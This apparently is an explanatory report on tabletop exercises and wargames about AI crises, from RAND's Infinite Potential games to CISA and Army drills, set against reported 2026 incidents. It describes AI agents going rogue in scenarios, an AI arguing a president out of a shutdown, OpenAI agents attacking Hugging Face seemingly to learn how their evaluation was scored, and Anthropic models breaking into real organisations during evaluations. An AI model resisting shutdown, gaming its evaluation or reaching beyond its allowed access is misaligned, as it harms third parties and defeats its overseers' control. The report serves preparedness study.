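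The Project considers it plausible that AI could improve up to five times slower or faster than in the story. At the slowest pace, those eight months would become 40, long enough for a presidential election and for Congress to pass a law. They would shrink to about seven weeks at the fastest pace, and the game would be over before the first round ended.

The organisers reply, in part, that the pace comes from research separate from the games. Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, sets out the argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). In response to sceptics who think a shortage of computing power would hold progress back, he says that about half of recent progress came from better algorithms. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times faster while the supply of chips stayed the same, overall progress would still be about five times faster.

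Sceptics respond that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also need chips. The Project therefore asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no more computing power. Most said somewhat faster. Alexander argues that such gains compound, so that superintelligence arrives in about a year. He is more sceptical that superintelligent systems would then rebuild industry in another year.

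The survey answer "somewhat faster" is compatible with either accelerating or slowing progress, because the pace also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If each generation of AI speeds up research by 30% and the next one takes 20% more work to build, it arrives in about 8% less time than the last one did, and progress accelerates. If it takes 40% more work, it arrives in about 8% more time, and progress slows.

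The Project has also been open about the forecast's limits. It compared its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, offered to pay for good alternative scenarios, and in July 2025 pushed its median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. The start date matters little to the exercise, and far less than the speed of AI progress afterward, because the players would face the same eight months if they started in 2028 or 2029.

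A better defence is that every emergency exercise assumes its emergency, as a flood drill assumes a flood. This is a fault only when someone cites the outcome as evidence of what will happen. Suppose people lose control in eight out of ten games, and a takeoff this fast has a 30% chance of occurring. Even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders, the overall chance of losing control could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, because the games provide no information about the other 70% of cases.

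Someone who played both the Project's exercise and The Endgame, a shorter game for about 40 people, has a separate complaint about the rulings. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a blog post prompted by The Endgame, they say they wished they could trust both games to respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of depending on whatever the game master had time to decide. They also say that an hour and a half of The Endgame may have taught them about as much as more than six hours of the Project's exercise.

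If 12 players each make one move in a half-hour round, and discussion takes 20 minutes, the game master has 50 seconds per move. In that time they may have to decide whether a cyberattack works, how Beijing responds and whether an AI can talk a president out of shutting it down. Prussian umpires also relied on their own judgment when they dropped their rulebooks in the 1870s, but they had fought in wars, while game masters have no experience of superintelligence to draw on.

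The organisers do not seem to have answered this complaint directly. They have answered a related one, that a handful of AI characters is too few when real systems could number in the millions and have different goals. They replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In "Optimal China", the five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a few characters were a fair approximation. This justifies using only a few AI characters, but a game master still has to decide what they can do.

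Another reader of the blog post asked Kokotajlo about the exercise's rules. A second game master who had them could start from the same point in April 2027 and make different rulings. Sentient Futures has released its scenario, slides and player cards, so anyone who doubts its result, in which chickens lead to a world war, can run the game again.

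## What did officials do in RAND's simulated AI emergencies?

RAND's exercises give players less freedom than Intelligence Rising or the AI 2027 game. In a typical session, nobody plays the AI, a rival country or a technology company, and the players' decisions do not change what happens next. But the sessions are short enough for busy people to attend, and some of the players have held the kind of government role they play.

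The scenario closest to a loss of control is called Robot Insurgency. In all four runs, players argued over who was behind a cyberattack, because the answer determined whether they should confront China or work with it. In all four, they also doubted that the US government could shut down the machines they wanted shut down. These findings are useful, but only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials.

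### Two hours as the president's advisers

Infinite Potential is RAND's AI version of the Day After format. Each two-hour session has 10 to 16 players, who usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. The setting is 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology otherwise much as they are now. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but does not have to imitate its current head.

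In the first turn, a specialist briefs the committee and answers its questions. The players then discuss their aims and the options their fictional staffs have drafted. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. Afterwards, they review their first set of decisions. In some sessions, they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

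A notetaker records the issues that decided the players' advice, the capabilities they wanted, and the playbooks, or prewritten response plans, that they lacked. The notes also cover capabilities that the discussion seemed to require but nobody asked for. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report.

When the first of these reports came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios over the past year, with more than 1,400 player-hours. That works out to about 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the series, now says on its web page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

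### An attack with three possible culprits

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency over two months starting in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and the briefing does not say who is responsible.

The players considered three main culprits, and each called for a different policy towards China. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would require the United States to respond forcefully and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the president would want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States and China would have to work together very quickly to lock down networks before it spread.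 The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

An invented example shows how much attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, can help. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that China did it, a 30% chance that a rogue AI did, and a 20% chance that terrorists did. Preparing for a conflict with China and working with China then each have a 50% chance of being the right response. If the committee waits for investigators who are right 90% of the time, its chance of choosing correctly rises to 90%. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys more than about 44% of the benefit of the right response, since 0.9 × (1 − 0.44) is roughly 0.5. This calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but a mistaken move towards war is probably worse than a week of wasted diplomacy, which strengthens the case for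 waiting.

The players felt strong pressure not to wait. In all four sessions they worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. The threat of a second attack makes it more important to attribute the first one correctly, but leaves less time to do so.

The players did find some "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures make sense against any of the three culprits, but officials could still regret them, because a data centre isolated by mistake might be running a hospital's records. The players said that they could not estimate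 the wider social and economic effects of the emergency measures they wanted.

In every session, players also questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems most needed protection, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list names whole sectors, such as energy, so it is a poor guide to what to unplug first. Private companies own most of the machines and foreign companies make many of them, so any shutdown would depend on cooperation that nobody had arranged.

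Some players wanted manufacturers to build physical off-switches into their products. In two sessions that worked backwards from the crisis, players discussed security and civil rights objections to the idea. The security objection is serious because anyone who stole access to a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in the country could stop them too.

### When the culprit is an AI

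The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they do not communicate.

Every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Players suggested everything from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, presumably including much of what the country would need to recover. Every group also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China set up in advance for this particular danger. Some players in each session wanted a plan to keep AI research going during an attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. That plan might conflict with isolating data centres, which AI research needs.

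Players in only one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications. All four groups favoured responses that would have required the government to coordinate on a large scale with companies, allies and civil society over those same networks.

The sharpest recorded disagreement came when two groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players wanted something like wartime civil defence, in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others said vigilantes would smash equipment needed to end the crisis and could make the damage worse. Neither group settled the matter, but both agreed that the government needed a plan for what to tell people.

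Smith and colleagues report what players considered and wanted, but not what each group finally recommended to the president. Readers therefore can't tell, for example, how many of the four committees would have mobilised against China in the first turn, a week before learning that they needed its help.

### Who was in the room

The four groups were very different from one another, as the figures from Smith and colleagues show.

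| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 current or former officials were in the fourth session, which had no analysts. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one had a government background. The report's text describes two groups as mixing former principals with analysts, which does not fit its count of zero former principals in the third session. The officials included former deputy secretaries from several administrations, and the former officials had generally spent five years or more in senior roles.

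This mix of participants strengthens some findings. Doubts about shutdowns and the wish for a back channel to China came up in all four sessions, so both officials and analysts raised them. The mix weakens other findings, because the report attributes them to "one exercise" or "two exercises" without identifying them. It would help to know whether officials or junior analysts noticed that the telephones might not work, or considered asking citizens to destroy robots.

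The guest list also probably overrepresented people who take the subject seriously. RAND first invited offices that already worked on AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. It deliberately included people without technical expertise. But a real Principals Committee would consist of whoever held the jobs at the time, and some of them might dismiss the idea of a rogue AI for longer than these players did.

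### Racing China, or making a deal with it

RAND's first published report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which no attack has occurred. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

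The players first had to decide whether either claim was believable, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. They then disagreed about what to do. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, for example by investing more, loosening energy rules, or giving AI companies access to sensitive and even classified data. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

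Much of this disagreement stemmed from different beliefs about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would wanted to act fast, bypassing normal government procedures, and were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. The exercise can't settle who was right, but it does show that officials in a real crisis could draw opposite conclusions from the same intelligence report, for reasons that have little to do with the report. They would do better to debate first-mover advantage before a crisis, when they have months rather than a week.

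Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times in 2025, gives the players a reason to act before they know what is happening. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's report on the game. US intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs faults in software. As it repairs them, American spies lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive, and the attacks might come from an AI that its operators no longer control.

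Many players argued for escalation, either by sabotaging LING MAO or by using the remaining access before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". Players in Robot Insurgency had called for better attribution so that they could pick the right response, but in Cyber Surprise many were ready to strike at China without it, because they were losing the means to strike day by day. In the earlier invented example, waiting was worthwhile unless delay destroyed 44% of the benefit. If China is closing most of the access within a week, the delay easily destroys that much.

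Second-placed teams in Intelligence Rising also attacked leading teams that they feared they would soon be unable to stop. Both games point to the same danger, but their designers had built in the limited time to act. The agreement between the games therefore shows how informed people respond to such a time limit, not how likely one is to occur.

### Riots, viruses and lost jobs

In the Societal Warfare scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players have to work out for themselves that China is responsible. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, they struggled to do this and to choose a response while it could still make a difference. They could not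 easily tell protest from foreign influence, or an intrusion by hackers from sabotage.

A further problem in the games, which a committee in Washington can easily overlook, is that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND recommends deciding in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state lines.

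Players concluded that the hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This finding is harder to accept than the others listed. It may be true of real propaganda, but nobody in the game was exposed to any. The designers decided that the campaign would work, and the players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, suggested why. Researchers could test the explanation by showing such messages to members of the public and measuring the effect.

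*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, more than twice as many as played the Robot Insurgency scenario. In Viral Uplift, someone has accidentally released a virus that an AI model generated. A pandemic follows, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The players' advice depended on whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to build or changes the threat completely, and on whether a government can do more by restricting AI models or by pursuing the people who might misuse them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. But their first priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would be worth having whatever the answers to those questions and would also help in a natural outbreak. That makes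 it a safer investment than most other items on RAND's lists.

RAND's report on loss of control covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026 and combines five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two on energy, set in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. These scenarios involve decisions well beyond the White House. For example, a government that wants to shut down part of its power grid to stop an AI needs the companies that run the grid, and possibly neighbouring countries, to agree. RAND looked for capabilities and playbooks that would help when control over the technology, the economy and public confidence in institutions might all fail together. A capability that players request in several different crises is a better investment than one that is useful in only one.

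RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on a differently defined set of 26 games about economic disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also found no way to adopt AI fast enough to keep up with China without risking worse unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground to China. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios.

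The game counts in these reports add up to 102, but that total probably includes some games more than once. Cyber Surprise has its own report and also appears in the one on loss of control, and Business and Civil Society appears in both of the 26-game reports. When two reports agree, their findings may come partly from the same conversations.

### The view from Ottawa

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran a different kind of exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry spent a day considering five possible futures for AI by 2030. In the first, AI stalls at roughly its current level. In the second, it becomes much more capable but falls short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence: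 two or more controllable systems in competition, a single controllable system that gives one actor overwhelming power, and systems that nobody controls.

Participants in this scenario workshop compared futures instead of responding to a crisis as it unfolded, so it wasn't strictly a tabletop exercise and can't show what officials do under pressure. It does consider the question from the position of a country with little hope of winning a race between the United States and China.

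*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports a proposal to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable. It also suggests that if the leading powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should lay the groundwork for agreements those powers could join later. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, players in American roles could seriously debate whether to race, because their country might win.

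It is difficult to tell how much of this came from the officials, because participants received a background paper beforehand and the report combines their discussion with the existing literature. The report's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Three of the five futures the organisers chose already contained superintelligence, so a group that took the exercise seriously would almost certainly have reached this conclusion.

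### Wishes, not tested remedies

RAND writes both turns of a scenario before the players arrive. In Robot Insurgency, the agents will have spread around the world by the second turn even if the committee isolates every suspicious data centre in the first. Neither the players nor RAND can therefore learn whether the players' advice would have worked. Players said they wanted a rapid attribution team, which suggests they felt they knew too little, but the games don't show whether anyone could build such a team or whether it would have improved their decisions.

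Smith and colleagues plan to address part of this in later runs. They may give players the ability to identify the source of the attack quickly, or a scenario in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. They may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. RAND could learn most by giving half the groups the extra ability and the other half the original scenario, then comparing their advice. That would show whether players use the ability well, though engineers would still have to find out whether it is possible to build.

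Players also gave up nothing by asking for more. The Robot Insurgency report lists seven capabilities and five playbooks, from backup systems for food and finance to rules of engagement for fighting an AI, and a player could ask for all 12. RAND could give each committee an imaginary $10 billion and make it choose, which would reveal much more about its priorities. Viral Uplift partly addresses this by naming the capability that players ranked highest.

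A notetaker who has to look for missing capabilities is likely to find some in every session, especially when the notes can include needs that players only implied. For the 26 economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. This is a reasonable way to handle so many notes, but it adds another layer of interpretation between the players and the findings.

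A handful of runs is quite good for finding gaps, provided that the groups think differently from one another, but very poor for estimating how often leaders would choose to escalate. Suppose each group has a 25% chance of noticing a particular problem, such as compromised telephones. A single run will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one group notices it rises to 68% with four runs (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94% with ten.

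RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action as it went along, to sharpen the discussion. This is an old practice with the format. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of a Day After exercise in 1995, in evolving versions that each helped to refine the ideas. Such changes are sensible when developing a scenario, but the fourth session of Robot Insurgency, which had the most officials, also came after any changes RAND made following the first three. If its players had behaved differently, nobody could have told whether the cause was their experience or changes to the script.

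Some researchers design games to avoid this problem. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe wargames that work as experiments and produce large datasets on human decisions. Their game Tantalus can record when a player who is preparing an attack changes their mind after receiving a threat. Day After sessions cannot record this because they have no opponent to threaten. RAND has a separate game about AGI and relations between states, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), but does not use it for these reports.

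Girven says the series is for preparedness, not prediction, which fits what it can do. He goes too far in claiming that the sessions show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Measuring the quality of a decision requires determining its result or scoring it against a standard, and the published format includes neither.

### Has any government taken the advice?

There seems to be no public evidence that a government has adopted a recommendation because of these exercises, but one could have done so without disclosing it. Contingency plans for an attack on the United States would probably be secret, and a current official who took part could have changed something at work without telling RAND. RAND researchers have offered the advice more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, for example, calls on the government to prepare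 for contingencies such as a loss of control.

The channel to China is the recommendation that has come closest to being carried out. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, was still urging the United States to create diplomatic channels on AI with its allies and China. In late September, Axios reported that the US government had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. All four Robot Insurgency groups had wanted something similar, but no public evidence links the exercise to the announcement. Others had also recommended such a channel, and real attacks by AI agents that summer gave both governments a more obvious reason to talk.

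RAND's reports have no equivalent of the improvement plan that follows a US emergency exercise, because no agency commissioned the findings and so none has to respond to them. RAND started the series on its own initiative and funded it from its own income and donations. A government department co-hosted the Ottawa workshop, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota call its findings preliminary and present them as a starting point for more detailed planning.

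## What have governments and AI companies rehearsed, and did it show in 2026?

The people who would handle a real AI incident have also held exercises, sometimes to test a draft plan. The best-documented ones are American and concern attacks on AI systems or attacks by an enemy that uses AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. Comparing that incident with the exercises shows which problems they anticipated, but the organisers have published too little for anyone to tell whether the exercises helped.

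### CISA's two exercises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks. On 13 June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, brought together more than 50 people from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies, and from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. CISA's list of participants does not name Anthropic, Google or Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked two years later, but any of them may have attended, because the list ends with "other leading technology firms".

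The scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, and participants worked through how they would share information and respond together. They first had to agree on terms, including with companies that were new to the group. Clayton Romans, who runs CISA's partnership with industry, told CyberScoop that an AI incident could mean danger to the AI system itself or to another system that an AI had created. If one company counts a successful jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) as an incident and another counts only stolen data, a rule to report every incident within a day will produce very different reports from each.

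Romans also said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies, and the companies whom to contact in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Kyle Wilhoit, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said it helped identify possible new threats. The contacts are the more believable benefit, because if only one person speaks at a time, 50 people in four hours have less than five minutes each. That is enough to learn who does what, but not to analyse a new kind of attack.

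Contact lists also go out of date. Suppose a fifth of the people on a list change jobs every year. After two years, 64% of them are still in place, and if a call needs one particular person at each end, the chance that both are still there is about 41%. CISA could call every number on its list a few times a year, which would cost much less than another exercise.

A second exercise later in 2024 involved AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were building AI into their systems. Participants tested a draft of CISA's playbook for AI security incidents. The agency published the playbook in January 2025 to help coordinate the response among government, industry and foreign partners. CISA sensibly used the first exercise to find out what a plan needed, then wrote the plan and tried it on people who might have to use it. RAND's players kept asking for playbooks, and CISA wrote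 one, although for a narrower problem than the ones they faced.

It is much harder to find out what the exercises achieved. CISA's web page on the two events, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, lists objectives that include examining how companies deal with a multi-stage incident and finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans. In September 2025, the page offered the first exercise's scenario for download, which lets others run it again, but gave no account of what participants did, which weaknesses they found or how the draft playbook changed as a result.

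CISA has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A list of weaknesses would help attackers, and companies would speak less freely if they expected their mistakes to be made public. But the agency could publish how many weaknesses participants found and how many had been fixed a year later, without describing them.

### The Army and its suppliers

The US Army has since held two exercises with technology companies, but for a different purpose. In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll brought together about 15 chief executives. According to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), that event launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI to troops in the field, budget planning and supply chains.

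On 27 April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services attended a half-day sequel at the Pentagon. The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy uses AI to attack the Army's networks continuously, and the attacks adapt faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked the executives to identify existing AI tools that could give its defenders a decisive advantage.

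The Army designed the event to speed up its adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, and it put the question to companies that sell them, which were unlikely to recommend buying less AI. Still, the discussion seems to have gone beyond sales, because Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army has not said what the points were. It intended to start trying promising tools within 30 to 90 days, so outsiders can at least ask whether any trial had begun by late July.

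The choice of attacker is the main limit on what these exercises can show about AI crises. The AI in the Army's scenario belonged to an enemy, and OpenAI was there to help with the defence. CISA's first exercise concerned the compromise of an AI system. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that anyone asked an AI company's staff what they would do if they learned that their own agents were the attackers.

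### What AI companies say they rehearse

AI companies are in the best position to practise that. In October 2026, OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" in which they discuss and work through a range of possible scenarios, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Anthropic declined to comment.

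OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise but gives little basis for judging one. It omits the scenarios, how often the exercises take place, whether senior executives attend, and any changes the company made as a result. The same description could apply to a security team that spends an hour talking through a stolen password or a board that spends a day deciding whether to switch off its best model.

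Curi's other sources suggest that much of the planning is about politics. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet, power or water, and they are preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow. The planning includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses on educating members of Congress. Companies know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws politicians would pursue after a disaster.

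It is reasonable for a company to rehearse hearings, but containing an incident takes a different skill. A company could get very good at explaining itself to senators and still be slow to notice that something had gone wrong. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. If they mean it, practising the first day of the incident is at least as urgent as practising the hearings.

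A bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch on advanced AI, but experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Players in RAND's games had the same doubt about vehicles and robots. The companies' planners also note that anyone can already download many capable open-weight models, so a switch controlled by the developer would not shut down those copies.

Outsiders could learn more from written commitments to hold exercises. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for how it handles increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic promised exercises to check its readiness for safety incidents. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause unless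 it had a significant lead over its competitors.

That change makes a pause harder to rehearse, whatever drills the new version calls for. Under a fixed rule, an exercise can test whether staff notice that a model has crossed the line and whether the person in charge then orders a stop. If the decision also depends on the company's lead over its competitors, somebody has to estimate how far along they are, possibly within days and without their help. Two reasonable managers could disagree about whether the policy required them to act on the same dangerous model.

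OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set up a Safety Advisory Group and a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", or kinds of danger the company had not yet thought of. The 2025 version describes how OpenAI defines capability levels that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, then tests its models against them. By setting these thresholds, OpenAI commits to a response before anyone knows which model will trigger it, much as it would with a crisis playbook.

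Accounts differ on who would run a crisis response at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company closed its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither account shows that the company became less prepared. But a reorganisation can break habits that people formed in an exercise, so a company that has just moved these responsibilities has good reason to hold another exercise.

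### Nine days to recognise its own agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's website, where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage of it.

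OpenAI recognised its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the public disclosure. Investigators in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario take a week to reach a similar conclusion. RAND's timing was close, though with only one real case to compare, this could easily be luck. Slow attribution also troubled players in the Societal Warfare games, and it is the pattern from the games that recurred most clearly in 2026.

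In RAND's game, which was set in the White House, players waited for intelligence agencies to identify the source of the attack. In July, the company that had been running the agents made that discovery itself. A government that wants quick attribution should therefore find out how fast each AI company can check whether an attack came from its own systems, which depends as much on record-keeping as on intelligence.

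That check is more useful for identifying runaway agents than for ruling them out. Only the company that owns the agents has to recognise them, but ruling them out, as a president would want to do before blaming China, requires a correct answer from every company. If five companies each have a 90% chance of answering correctly within a day, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. Even then, the culprit could be a downloaded open-weight model, and no company would have a record of what it did.

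CISA could rehearse this with its existing partners. It could send each company traces of an invented attack, including some made to match that company's own agents, and time how long staff take to reply "ours" or "not ours". This would be a functional exercise rather than a discussion, because staff would have to search real records. CISA could also compare the response times from year to year.

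Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months therefore passed between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure, including the time Anthropic took to notice the break-ins and the time it took to investigate and decide what to publish. Exercises that practise decision-making may speed up the investigation and the decision to publish, but they don't help a company notice a break-in.

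The agents' motives also became clearer than they do in Robot Insurgency. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation was being scored. But this explanation came more than six weeks after the attack began, too late for a committee deciding in the first week whether to expect a second attack.

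Curi's article includes another case that fits none of RAND's three culprits. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for help finding places to sell the data. The suspect is apparently an ordinary criminal who used models from several developers in more than one country, and each developer would have seen only part of the activity. A scenario writer who wanted to make attribution harder than it is in Robot Insurgency could start from this case.

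The 2026 incidents were all far smaller than those in the games. Robot Insurgency begins with 26 people dead, while Curi's article, written three months after the Hugging Face attack, treats the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as still to come. The events of 2026 can therefore be compared only with the opening of a scenario, when people are asking what has happened, and not with later decisions such as how a cabinet would respond to a thousand infected factories.

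### Phone numbers and rules for using them

RAND's notes list many missing contacts and plans. In their report on the Societal Warfare games, Smith and colleagues recommend partnerships between government and AI developers before a crisis, and joint attribution with allies. CISA's exercises had begun to build such a partnership by the summer of 2026. The White House also has a voluntary framework that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Officials and companies therefore had some reason to know each other already.

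The clearest sign of a gap was procedural. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company can have contact details for every relevant official and still lack rules for when to call them, who makes the call, and how certain the company must be first.

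An exercise is a good way for a company to find out, without an attack, whether it needs a reporting policy. In an invented example, an engineer on a Sunday evening thinks there is a 30% chance that the company's AI agents have broken into a hospital supplier. The security chief wants to wait for proof, the lawyer wants to say nothing in writing, and the head of communications asks whether the company has to tell the government, the supplier or both. If they are still arguing after an hour, the company needs a policy.

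### Can rehearsal take any credit?

OpenAI had more exposure to these exercises than most companies. It took part in CISA's first one in 2024, and its executives attended the Army's second one 75 days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the attackers, which could be read as evidence that the exercises helped it find the source or that they left it poorly prepared to recognise its own agents.

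The dates support neither of them. Suppose companies with practice take an average of seven days to trace an attack to their own agents, companies without practice take ten, and single cases typically vary by about five days either way. A company would then be only about 1.2 times as likely to take exactly seven days if practice had helped as if it had not. Someone who was 50% confident that it had helped should become about 55% confident. Even this small update requires knowing the two averages, which are unknown.

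The rehearsed scenarios were also a poor match for the event. An exercise about a hacked AI system prepares a company mainly to be a victim, or to help one. Some of that preparation, such as knowing whom to call, might carry over, but a security team that has practised looking for intruders may be slower to suspect its own agents. The exercises may have helped a little, hurt a little or made no difference, and the events of 2026 don't show which.

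Incident investigators could learn more from the next case, with little extra effort, by asking which of the people who handled it had taken part in an exercise, whether anyone opened a playbook, and whether the first useful phone call went to somebody the caller had already met. The answers would at least rule out cases in which the people who had practised were absent, though they would not prove that rehearsal works.

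### Companies did stop, for a while

No team in Intelligence Rising delayed its final deployment over safety, but real companies chose to delay several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's two later decisions.

| Made public in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
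|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met the controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
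| About 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
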